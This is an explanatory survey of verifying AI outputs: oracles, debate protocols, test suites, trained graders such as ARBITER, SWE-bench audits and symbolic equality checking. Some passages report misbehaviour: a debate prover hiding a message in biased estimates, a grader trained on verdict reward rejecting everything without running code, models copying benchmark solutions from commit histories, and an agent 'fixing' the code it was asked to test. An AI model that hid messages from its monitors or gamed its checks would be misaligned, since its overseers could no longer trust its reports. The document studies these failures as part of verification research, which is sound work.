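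For a grader with an interpreter, the number of calls is a poor measure of how much checking it does. A single call can run a program that performs 1,000 tests, or the whole binary search if the program can reach the optimisation service, and returns one bit.

The number of calls can also be a poor guide to cost. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) considers oracles that pursue a goal by themselves or have access to an environment such as files, databases or the web. It divides the token cost of a call into the part visible in the query and response and the part incurred inside the oracle. Two calls with similar queries and responses may differ greatly in hidden cost, because one triggers a short lookup and the other a long cycle of searching and repairing. The caller may not see the difference until they are billed. If the hidden part is much larger, making fewer calls may save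 more than shortening each query.

An oracle that can change its environment also risks what Wang calls goal loss. An action may leave the environment in a state from which the system can no longer reach the goal, unless it can return to an earlier state. For example, suppose a grader calls a coding agent to test a candidate program, and the agent "fixes" the program first. If the grader kept no copy of the original, it can no longer test it, because repeating the call would only test the repaired program again.

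### Theorems that fail with a black box

A tool is a black box if the grader can see its answers but not the process that produces them. A theorem relativises if it remains true when every machine it mentions receives the same black box, whichever box that is. The census argument relativises, for example, because the counting still works when the procedure that checks a witness calls the box. Buss and Hay report that, with some oracles but not others, polynomially many adaptive queries can decide more than one parallel round can, so no proof that relativises can settle whether adaptive queries are more powerful.

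Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that two of the best-known theorems about checking do not relativise. Under the first, IP = PSPACE, a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that uses polynomial memory, even one that takes exponential time, by tossing coins and questioning an untrusted prover of unlimited power. The second, the PCP theorem, shows how to encode a solution to any problem in NP so that a verifier can test it meaningfully by reading three randomly chosen bits. Both would be very attractive for grading, but they become false if the computation may call an arbitrary black box.

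Suppose a verifier must check the claim that no document in an archive of about 1.07 billion contradicts a candidate. The archive is a black box that takes a 30-bit document number and returns 1 if that document contradicts the candidate and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that a single prover could convince the verifier of the claim when it is true, and that the verifier makes 1,000 queries. If one document, chosen at random, is then changed so that it contradicts the candidate, a dishonest prover can send the same messages as before. The verifier can detect the change only by querying that document, which happens with a probability of about one in a million. It therefore accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one.

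If a short program with known code produced the answers, the claim would be a statement about that code, and the proof of IP = PSPACE would apply. The proof translates a computation into polynomials. Changing the program's output on a single input changes the corresponding polynomial's value at most of its points, so a few random tests are likely to reveal the change. The translation needs the code, and a list of answers from a black box is not enough.

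If the tool is a search engine or a closed API, the verifier has neither the code nor the index, so these theorems offer no way to confirm a claim about everything the service would return. With Python or Lean, the verifier can replace a tool call with the steps of the computation and treat the whole check as ordinary computation. A closed service may be more accurate than an open one, but the verifier still can't replace its calls this way.

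The same distinction appears in a theorem in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. The paper models an agent as a set of controllers with fixed rules and a family F of generators, each of which turns one string into another. A generator can be a language model or a tool, and the theorem treats them all as oracles. A controller can query any generator, or start a new run on a subproblem and wait for the result. Each run can hold at most L symbols at once, including its current query and answer, but the work inside the generators is not counted.

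For L at least as large as the input, a machine with F as its oracles can decide, in time 2^O(L), anything the agent decides. If an ordinary machine can compute every generator in F in time 2^O(L) and memory O(L), the oracles are unnecessary, and the theorem limits the agent and its tools together. An interpreter with suitable time and memory limits meets this condition. With a closed API, the theorem limits only what the agent can do relative to the API, whose computational power may be unknown.

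These theorems still assume that the black box is fixed, which rules out tools with a changing state. A live search engine, for example, can give two provers different results for the same query, so they can disagree without either lying. If both provers consulted a saved copy of the results, the oracle would be fixed again, but the verdict would then be about the copy.

### Checking a long computation by debate

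A second prover can solve the problem with the archive. If one prover falsely claims that no document contradicts the candidate, its opponent can name one that does, and the verifier can check it with one query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues develop this idea into doubly-efficient debate, in which two provers, A and B, argue about the result of a computation M that calls an oracle. The honest prover needs only polynomial time, the verifier needs much less, and the honest prover wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

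Suppose that M checks a report with 300 citations. It asks a database whether each source supports the sentence that cites it, keeps a running count of the yes answers, and accepts if the count reaches 300. The version of the protocol with cross-examination, in which the verifier may read selected parts of the argument, works as follows:

1. A claims that M accepts and writes out a full transcript with all 300 answers, the running counts and the final verdict.
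2. B names one step that it considers wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks the step. If B disputes the answer for citation 217, the verifier sends that query to the database. If B disputes a running count, the verifier does one addition and needs no query.
4. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it is not.

If the report passes M, A can write the true transcript, which has no wrong step for B to find. If the report fails, any transcript that ends in "accept" must contain a wrong step, which B can find by running M itself. The verifier makes at most one query, whether there are 300 citations or 300,000. In general, if M takes T steps and sends queries of length l, each honest prover needs time proportional to T log T and the verifier needs time proportional to l log T. Without B, a verifier that checked 10 of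 the 300 answers at random would find a single false answer only about 3% of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol without cross-examination, which amounts to a binary search for an error. In the cup puzzle with 100,000 moves, A first states the order of the cups after 50,000 moves. B says whether the error lies before or after that point, and A then states the order in the middle of the disputed half. After 17 rounds a single move is left, which the verifier checks. The verifier has to read a full description of the machine's state in each round, so the protocol works best when the computation uses little memory, as in this puzzle, where the state includes the order of only five cups.

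The verifier makes few queries because the provers work out the other answers. In the citation example, A has to obtain 300 answers and B may have to obtain them again, so the total can rise from 300 queries to 601. This saves nothing if every database query takes the same resources. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have human judgement in mind, where the provers predict what a person would say and only the verifier asks a person. After training, their proposal uses no human answers, and the system accepts A's output unless B objects.

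The theorem assumes that the provers can predict the oracle very accurately on every query, and that the argument for the verdict is short enough that a person could in principle check all of it. It also assumes that the oracle is right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if it answers some queries wrongly. The protocol shows only whether M accepts, so if M sends the oracle the wrong question about each source, an honest debate will confirm the wrong verdict.

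It can also reject a correct claim if A defends it with a faulty transcript. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* suggests how common such transcripts may be. In one experiment, small transformers learned to decide whether the player to move could force a win on a 4×4 Go board. A model that wrote its reasoning as one continuous text gave the right label for 96.9% of new positions similar to its training data, but it also wrote a valid search leading to that label for only 81.6%. In a debate, a competent opponent could win most of the cases where the label was right but the search was not, by pointing to the invalid step. The recursive model, which solved each subproblem in a separate context, had a much smaller gap, with 99.2% correct labels and 96.9% valid searches.

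### Oracles with random answers

Human raters disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers yes with some fixed probability for each query. In their example, a model reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. For a certain study, A estimates that a rater would call it flawed with probability 3/4. If B objects, the verifier asks raters, and A wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 3/4.

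The number of raters depends on a sensitivity K. If no answer probability changes by more than δ, the probability that M accepts must change by less than Kδ. The verifier's queries grow with K² but not directly with the length of the computation. However, the constants are so large that, by the published formula, settling one dispute takes about 20 million samples when K = 1. The citation check has a K of 300 if the true answers are all close to certain, because small doubts about 300 citations add up, and the formula then gives about 1.8 trillion samples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work, and smaller ones may suffice, but the theorem guarantees savings only when K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. For the citation check, asking about all 300 sources directly would take far fewer samples.

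Sampling also leaves A some room to shift its estimates. With K = 1, the verifier rejects an estimate only if it differs from the sampled share by at least 1/600. Holland and colleagues study what a prover could do with this freedom. In their model, A's objective is both to win the debate and to convey information about a hidden yes-or-no hypothesis unrelated to the task. It shifts its estimates slightly up if the hypothesis is true and slightly down if it is false. Each shift is too small to make A lose the debate, but all the shifts are in the same direction.

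The information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift, until the transcript reveals the hypothesis completely. Halving the shift therefore requires four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. This means a long debate can carry a hidden message even when the verdict is correct and each estimate is accurate. This is a mathematical result and does not show that current models behave this way.

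As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues add a check for errors that persist in one direction over a sliding window of rounds. This leaves less room for consistent shifts but gives the verifier more work. They claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied. A prover might still convey information in other ways, such as by choosing which true statements to make.

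## What do running code and passing tests establish?

Running a program in an interpreter shows what the program did on one input. A test suite runs the program repeatedly and checks each result. Developers use passing tests to support a claim about every input the program might receive, but that claim can be false even if the interpreter executed every run correctly.

### One run and a claim about all inputs

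Suppose a task asks for a function that decides whether a year from 1601 to 9600 is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. One candidate leaves out the exception:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The candidate gives the right answers for 2024 and 2025 but wrongly returns True for 1900. That single run shows that it is incorrect.

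Let D be the set of legal inputs, and let S(x, y) mean that the specification allows output y for input x. A candidate p is correct if S(x, p(x)) holds for every x in D. A failing test on one legal input shows that p is incorrect, while a passing test confirms the condition for that input only. A failing input resembles a witness in NP, because it may be hard to find but is usually much easier to check.

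If D is small, tests can cover all of it. The leap-year task has 8,000 legal inputs, and a candidate that gives the right answer for each is correct, provided it always returns the same output for the same input. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

A refutation also needs a valid test, meaning one whose input is legal and whose check agrees with the specification. A failure on the year 1500 would not count against a leap-year candidate, because 1500 is outside the range. A failure on a test that wrongly expected True for 1900 would not count either.

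### How often random tests miss a fault

Suppose a fault shows on a fraction f of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently and at random. All n tests miss the fault with probability (1 − f)^n:

| Share of inputs that show the fault | 100 tests | 300 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.05 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.37 |

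If 300 random tests all pass, the tester can reject fault rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. The probability that the candidate is correct also depends on how many candidates were wrong to begin with, so it need not be 95%.

The formula's result depends heavily on where the inputs come from. The leap-year candidate is wrong for three years in every 400, or 0.75%, so a test of 100 years drawn from the full range misses the fault with probability 0.47. A tester who draws only from 1901 to 2099 will miss it however many tests they run, because the only century year in that period is 2000, which the candidate gets right. Someone who thinks to check century years could find the fault with the first test.

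*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a programming contest, that passed all the official tests but were then broken by ARBITER, a grader the researchers trained to find failing inputs. The first program sorts up to 200,000 cows into groups with identical strategies, then, for each group, runs a loop whose length is the square of the group's size. ARBITER compared the program with a simple solver on 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answer. It then read the loop and put all 200,000 cows in one group, which forced the program through 40 billion steps. Random inputs would almost never produce such a group. The second program uses zero to mean "no constraint", although zero is also a legal value for a constraint, and ARBITER broke it with a 14-byte input.

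The formula also assumes that the tests had no influence on which candidate the grader receives. Suppose a model writes ten programs, each with a fault on 1% of inputs, and tries each one on 100 fresh random tests. Each program has a 37% chance of passing all its tests, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 99%. If the model submits only a program that passed, rerunning that program's 100 tests gives the grader no new evidence. Optimising candidates against a test suite tends to favour programs whose faults the suite misses.

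### Programs that passed before somebody broke them

The Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese site for competitive programming, keeps a public record of programs that passed its tests and later turned out to be wrong. On many problems, users can challenge a program with full marks by submitting an input designed to break it. The site uses a validator program to check that the input is legal, runs a reference solution to get the expected output, and compares the challenged program's output with it. If the challenge succeeds, the site adds the input to its tests and rejudges every program with full marks on that problem.

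Xu, Zhou and colleagues built UOJ-Bench from these records (*Beyond Problem Solving*, 2026). In one of its tasks, a model has to find an input on which a faulty program fails. The hard set contains 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests before a user found a fault. The easy set contains 479 programs with faults that the standard tests expose.

The researchers included the 1,046 programs because they were wrong, so the count doesn't show how often UOJ's tests pass a faulty program. A further sample of 5,060 full-mark programs with no known fault gives a better indication. With repeated attempts, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B found failing inputs for over 10% of them. But the sample draws more heavily on problems where users had often broken solutions, so the rate across the whole site is probably lower.

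Xu, Zhou and colleagues estimate that using language models to check all of UOJ's roughly 100,000 annual submissions this thoroughly would cost about $100,000 a year, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging.

Other collections have similar problems. In a dataset of contest programs, *CodeHacker* (2026) found about 6,000 cases where the original, weaker tests gave a verdict that disagreed with the program's correctness label.

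### Where does the expected output come from?

The calendar rule determines what the leap-year function should return, but many programs have no rule that a tester can easily apply. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) calls a program non-testable if it has no test oracle, or if finding the correct output would take an impractical amount of effort. One example is a program written to find an answer nobody knew.

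A tester can sometimes recognise a wrong output without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a website about software testing, illustrates this point of Weyuker's with the cosine function. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so 4.2 can't be the cosine of 72. This check is one-sided too, since 0.5 is also wrong but would pass.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) describes several kinds of test oracle, including a written specification, an older version of the program, a human judge, a second program for the same task, and implicit expectations, such as that a program should not crash.

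A grader that writes its own tests also has to supply the expected outputs. If it writes `assert is_leap(1900) == False`, Python checks whether the candidate returns False, but the language model decided that False was correct. If the model had misremembered the calendar rule, the test would have checked for the wrong answer just as reliably. Even though the transcript shows that code ran, the language model still made the hard judgement about what the function should return.

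It is very common for a language model to write a check that some other mechanism runs. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models help decide whether software behaves correctly. Of these, 65 use this arrangement, and in 16 the model judges the behavior itself.

The model can also use the interpreter to calculate expected outputs. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes TestChain, in which one agent designs the inputs and another uses Python to calculate the expected outputs. This should reduce mistakes in arithmetic, but not mistakes about the rule the code should follow.

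A worse method is to copy the expected output from the candidate. In the leap-year case, the test would then expect True for 1900, so the faulty program would pass and a corrected program would fail. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They inserted small faults into 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then gave a language model the old code and the faulty new code and had it write tests for the change.

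Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions. The imbalance arose partly because the model revised each test for up to six turns until it passed on the code it was given. Test generators commonly work this way, assuming the code is correct. A grader can't assume that about a candidate, so it should take its expected outputs from the task.

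Comparing the candidate with a second program removes the need to predict each output. But as Deng and colleagues point out, a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. Agreement can also mislead, because both programs may share an error or the input may break the task's promise about which inputs are valid. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) studies expected outputs that come from running programs on such invalid inputs. For example, if the year 1500 is outside a task's stated range, several leap-year programs might still all return False for it. A test that expects False would then reject a correct candidate that raises an error for years outside the range.

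### A grader that must produce a failing input

ARBITER receives a problem statement and one candidate program, and can run Python and shell commands in an isolated sandbox. It has no access to the official tests, a reference solution or a validator. It then submits a verdict and a written diagnosis. For any suspected fault other than a failure to compile, it also submits a short Python program that prints one input meant to make the candidate fail.

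An external judge checks that the input is legal, then uses it to test the candidate against a reference solution. ARBITER does not receive the result while it is working on that candidate. The researchers therefore have a stronger test oracle than the grader does, and they use it only for training and evaluation.

Deng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on 20,000 candidates from 6,145 problems. About 85% of the candidates were wrong. In a diagnostic run, the reward depended only on whether the verdict was right. The training reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts without any tool calls rose from 45% to above 70%. This probably happened because a model can be right on about 85% of the training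 candidates by rejecting them all, without running any code.

The final reward depends mostly on evidence. For a faulty candidate that compiles, it adds up as follows:

| What the grader achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| It rejects the candidate | 0.05 |
| Its input-generating program runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the candidate | 0.75 |
| It names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

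A rejection with a legal input that doesn't break the program therefore earns only 0.20. For a correct candidate, the grader earns the full 1.00 just by accepting it, because no single input can prove a program correct. The grader can still guess in this case. If it breaks a program that the official tests accepted, it earns an extra 0.10.

UOJ-Bench's fault-finding sets contain only faulty programs, so a grader that rejected every program would have perfect verdict accuracy. To test both kinds of verdict, Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge from 39 problems in the 2026 USACO contests. It has 900 programs by five language models and five human programmers, and the official tests accept one third of them. They had to supply the validators themselves because USACO doesn't publish any.

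| | No tools | Tools, before training | Tools, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs broken, both benchmarks | 16.10% | 40.61% | 62.67% |
| Faulty programs broken, UOJ-Bench hard set | 10.85% | 31.47% | 50.66% |
| Correct verdicts, USACO-Judge | about 65% | 71.41% | 87.41% |

Tools helped the untrained model find failing inputs much more than they helped it reach correct verdicts. Its verdict accuracy on USACO-Judge was 71.41%, not far above the about 67% that a grader would get by rejecting every program. On the hard set of UOJ-Bench, its verdict accuracy fell from 87.57% without tools to 67.43% with them. Perhaps the model ran a few tests, found no failures and treated this as proof that the program was correct. Unfinished attempts may also have contributed.

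Training improved both measures, but the trained grader still made many errors on the harder half of the contest divisions. About 83% of the programs it accepted there were correct, and it accepted only about 67% of the correct ones. In a separate comparison, the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each false acceptance. This penalty raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 77.78% to 80.98%, but lowered the share of correct programs that were accepted from 76.67% to 62.86%. They left it out of the final version.

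GPT-5.5, a stronger model, did better than ARBITER without any tools. It broke 81.51% of the faulty programs across the two benchmarks, although its output cost about $0.29 per candidate, compared with less than half a cent for ARBITER. The results therefore show what tools and training added to one fairly small model, not that a grader needs tools to find failing inputs.

Deng and colleagues also had three competitive programmers check 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses, and 83% were correct. When ARBITER reported a fault in a program that compiled, its input broke the program for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the others. An input that breaks the program is therefore good evidence for a diagnosis, but it doesn't confirm every statement in the diagnosis.

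The verdicts also helped choose between programs. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters wrote 64 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. A random choice was correct 66.2% of the time, and a choice based on one ARBITER verdict per program was correct 82.6% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 86.3%.

Outside a benchmark, a user may have no validator or reference solution. The user can easily run a failing input from ARBITER, but somebody still has to decide whether the input is legal and whether the output is wrong. This is straightforward for the cow program, because the input follows the stated limits and the program runs out of time. The program that misused zero printed −1, meaning that no valid array exists. ARBITER showed that this was wrong by checking that an array containing only zero satisfied the constraint.

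### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a copy of the code and a description of an issue, and must change the code to resolve the issue. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, including tests from the project developers' own change.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

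One task is to change pylint, a program that analyses Python code, so that its diagrams show type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. A candidate that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error. The error is accurate, but the task didn't require a function with that name. In another task, the original change to the algebra library SymPy fixed three separate issues. The tests cover all three, although the description covers only one.

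*TestJack* (2026) instructs a benchmark auditor to treat the specification as the authority. The auditor should not report a defect if a candidate differs from the reference solution but also satisfies the specification.

A model may pass an unfair test for reasons other than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

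The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems. If all the others were sound, about 16% of the full benchmark would be flawed. OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, so the audit was more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient, which models would tend to pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

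This audit also found tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of all tasks, while the review with AI agents put it at 4.1%. The same benchmark can therefore reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the first error a false alarm and the second a miss, and describes test oracles as useful but sometimes leading to the wrong decision.

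### Time-outs, flaky tests and retained state

Unlike an ideal oracle, a real program may still be running when the grader reaches its time limit. If a program hasn't finished after ten seconds, it might finish in the eleventh or run forever, and there is no general method for determining which. In a programming contest, the time limit is part of the specification, so exceeding it on the official machine counts as a failure. In other tasks, a time-out may show only that the machine was slow.

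Even contest verdicts can change with the hardware. For UOJ-Bench, Xu, Zhou and colleagues removed old programs that no longer failed on the site's current machines. Deng and colleagues ran the accepted programs for USACO-Judge several times to catch verdicts that changed with running time.

The grader's own code can time out too. In the cow example, ARBITER's first comparison program was too slow because it started a new process for every case, which had nothing to do with the candidate. Each complete attempt also had a 30-minute limit. During one training run, ARBITER's responses grew longer, and the share of faulty candidates it lost to aborted attempts rose from 4.5% to 17.7%. Its verdict accuracy fell from 74.8% to 57.8%, while the share of faulty programs it broke stayed at about 60%.

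A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. It may depend on timing, random numbers or a network connection. Small failure rates add up in a large test suite. If each of 1,000 tests independently fails a correct program 0.1% of the time, the program will fail at least one of them 63% of the time. Rerunning failed tests reduces this problem but can hide real, intermittent faults. A program with a fault that appears in half of all runs will pass at least one of three runs 87.5% of the time.

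Tests can also fail because of the environment. OpenAI reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail depending on the operating system or Python version. Charoosaei and colleagues guarded against such effects when they ran their generated tests on later versions of each project. They first ran each test on the version without the inserted fault, and skipped runs that timed out or failed to load the test. A grader rarely has a version known to be correct, but it can still record timeouts and loading failures as "no result" instead of counting them against the candidate.

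A test may leave behind files, database entries or stored results that affect the next run. A candidate might pass only because an earlier candidate created a file it needs. Running each candidate in a fresh copy of the environment prevents this, as long as the original copy is clean. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. A copied solution may be correct, so a grader could be right to accept it, but it doesn't show that the model could have written it.

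## When can computer algebra decide that two answers are equal?

Mathematics benchmarks usually come with a reference answer, and the grader has to decide whether the candidate's answer means the same thing. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from geometry. The problem asks at how many points inside an n-sided polygon its diagonals cross. The reference answer is C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four of the n corners, and the candidate wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. The two expressions are equal, but an automatic checker rejected the candidate's answer.

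### Subtracting and testing for zero

SymPy is a computer algebra system written in Python. To compare two answers with it, a checker goes through three steps:

1. It extracts the final answer from the candidate's text.
2. It parses both answers, which means converting them from typed notation such as LaTeX into SymPy expressions.
3. It subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the difference and tests whether the result is zero.

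Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face, has the same three stages of extraction, conversion and comparison, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

Suppose answer a is (x+1)² and answer b is x²+2x+1. SymPy's `==` operator returns False because it tests whether two expressions have the same form, according to SymPy's *Development Tips*. `simplify(a - b)` returns 0, which shows that the answers are equal. If b were x²−2x+1, it would return 4x.

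Two answers can be equal even when simplifying their difference gives a non-zero result. The system's own paper, *SymPy* (2017), describes `simplify` as a set of routines and heuristics, and these may miss the rewriting that would reduce the difference to zero. The method `equals` also tries numerical values. It returns False if the difference cannot be zero and None if it can't decide. Meurer warns in *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy* that a True can also be wrong, because agreement at random points does not prove equality.

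In Python, `if a.equals(b):` treats `None` the same as `False`, so a grader that doesn't test for `None` separately will reject candidates that SymPy hasn't shown to be wrong.

### Richardson's theorem

In 1968, the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression f(x) in a fairly ordinary class, whether f(x) = 0 for all real x. The class consists of the expressions built from the rational numbers, π, the natural logarithm of 2 and a variable x using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. Two formulas are equal exactly when their difference is zero everywhere, so no algorithm can decide equality for every pair of formulas in the class either.

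The proof is a reduction. A later version starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial P with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can answer this for every P. An algorithm for equality would provide one:

1. sin(πn) is zero exactly when n is a whole number. If we add sin²(πn) for each variable n to P², the sum reaches zero exactly when P has a whole-number solution.
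2. Suitable multipliers turn this sum into a function F that falls below 1 somewhere if P has such a solution, and otherwise stays at 1 or above.
3. The expression |F−1| − (F−1) is zero wherever F is at least 1, and positive elsewhere. It is therefore zero everywhere exactly when P has no whole-number solution.

Richardson's class has only one variable, so the full proof also needs a way to pack the variables of P into one.

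Inequality is easier to establish than equality. All the functions in the class are continuous, so if two of them differ anywhere, they differ at some fraction. A program that evaluates both functions at every fraction, to more and more digits, will eventually find the difference. If the functions are equal, this search never ends. A system that never gives a wrong answer must therefore leave some true equalities unconfirmed. This fits a warning in Smith and Robert's *what does Equal and == do in sympy* (2012) that `equals` may run for some time and then return None for an expression that is zero.

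Formulas without variables can also be hard to compare. Wolfram, the company behind Mathematica, gives an example in which both sides apply erf to equal quantities, log 4 + 2 log sin(π/8) and log(2 − √2). Mathematica's `Equal` leaves the comparison undecided. A heuristic test returns True, with a message that it could not prove the result, and a stronger simplifier can prove that the two sides are equal.

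### Formulas for which equality is decidable

A system can decide whether two polynomials with rational coefficients are equal by multiplying out every bracket and collecting like terms. The polynomials are equal exactly when all their coefficients match. SymPy recommends its `expand` command for this, with a(1+b) and a+ab as the example. Fractions of polynomials reduce to the same test, because A/B and C/D are the same rational function exactly when AD = BC.

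The polygon formulas belong to this class. Both expand to (n⁴ − 6n³ + 11n² − 6n)/24, so Richardson's theorem does not explain why the checker rejected the candidate.

A much larger class is also decidable. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about real numbers is true if the statement uses only addition, multiplication, equality, inequality, logical connectives, and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". This includes many questions about intervals and solution sets. Adding the sine function makes the class undecidable, because formulas with sine can define the set of whole numbers.

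### Testing polynomials at random points

Expansion can be very slow. The product (x₁+y₁)(x₂+y₂)…(x₃₀+y₃₀) fits on one line, but it has more than a billion terms when multiplied out. Evaluating it at one point takes only 30 additions and 29 multiplications.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the error of such a test. Suppose P and Q are different polynomials of degree at most d, and a tester draws the value of each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S. The probability that P and Q agree at that point is at most d/|S|. For degree 20 and a million possible values, the bound is 0.00002. With three independent points, the probability that they agree at all three is at most 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

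With one variable, the difference P − Q has degree at most 20, so it has at most 20 roots. The polynomials x²⁰ and x²⁰ + (x−1)(x−2)…(x−20) reach this limit, agreeing at exactly 20 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000.

Two different polynomials of degree 20 disagree on at least 99.998% of the points in this test. A disagreement proves that they differ, while agreement leaves a very small, known risk of false acceptance. Random tests of a program give no comparable guarantee, because a fault may affect an arbitrarily small fraction of inputs. No known method without random choices is guaranteed to run in polynomial time for all polynomials written as arithmetic circuits.

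The guarantee requires polynomials, a limit on their degree and exact evaluation. It fails for other functions, such as sin(πx), which is not the zero function but equals 0 at every whole number. A million tests at whole numbers would not distinguish it from 0.

### Exact and approximate numbers

Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so comparing it with 0.3 returns False. Rounding can also hide a real difference, because adding 1 to 10¹⁶ in floating point gives 10¹⁶. SymPy can avoid both errors by storing fractions exactly, as pairs of whole numbers.

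Many checkers instead accept any number close enough to the reference. This helps when the task asks for a decimal approximation, but it can let through wrong whole numbers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, mentions a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect.

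Comparing more digits reduces the risk of treating two different numbers as equal but does not remove it. The number e^(π√163) is about 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925. In standard floating point, it is indistinguishable from the whole number just above it. Forty digits are enough to separate them, but no general rule gives the number of matching digits that would prove equality for formulas of this kind.

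### What values may x take?

Suppose a task asks for a simpler form of √(x²), and the candidate answers x. That answer is correct if the task says that x is a length. If x can be any real number, the correct answer is |x|, because at x = −3 the square root is 3, not −3.

SymPy receives only a symbol called x, and the result depends on what the grader declares about it:

| What the grader declares | What SymPy returns for √(x²) | Does it match the answer x? |
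|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so x may be complex | √(x²), unchanged | No |
| x is real | \|x\| | No |
| x is positive | x | Yes |

All three results are correct for the query. If the task allows negative numbers but the grader declares x positive, the grader will falsely accept the candidate. If x is a length and the grader declares nothing, it will falsely reject the candidate. SymPy can't check whether the grader's assumptions about x fit the task, because it has no access to the task.

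Algebra systems can also ignore single points where a formula has no value. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, shows its `simplify` command returning "true" for the equation x+1 = (x²+2x+1)/(x+1), although the right-hand side is 0/0 at x = −1. This rarely matters if the answer is a general formula. But if the task is to find where the right-hand side equals zero, a grader that replaces it with x+1 will get the solution x = −1 when there is none.

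### How often are answer checkers wrong?

Developers usually compare answers with one of two kinds of checker. A rule-based checker is a fixed program that compares text or calls an algebra system, and a model-based checker is a language model that reads both answers.

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and generated two answers per problem. GPT-4o labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The table gives false rejection rates for answers written by one fairly strong model. The last column comes from a separate test on general science questions.

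| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mostly text matching | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math, reads LaTeX | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify, reads LaTeX | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

On the mathematics datasets, about 99% or more of the answers these checkers accepted were correct. Their false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, could still be higher than 1%. For example, if a checker accepts 700 correct answers and 7 of 200 wrong ones, 99% of the answers it accepts are correct, but its false acceptance rate is 3.5%.

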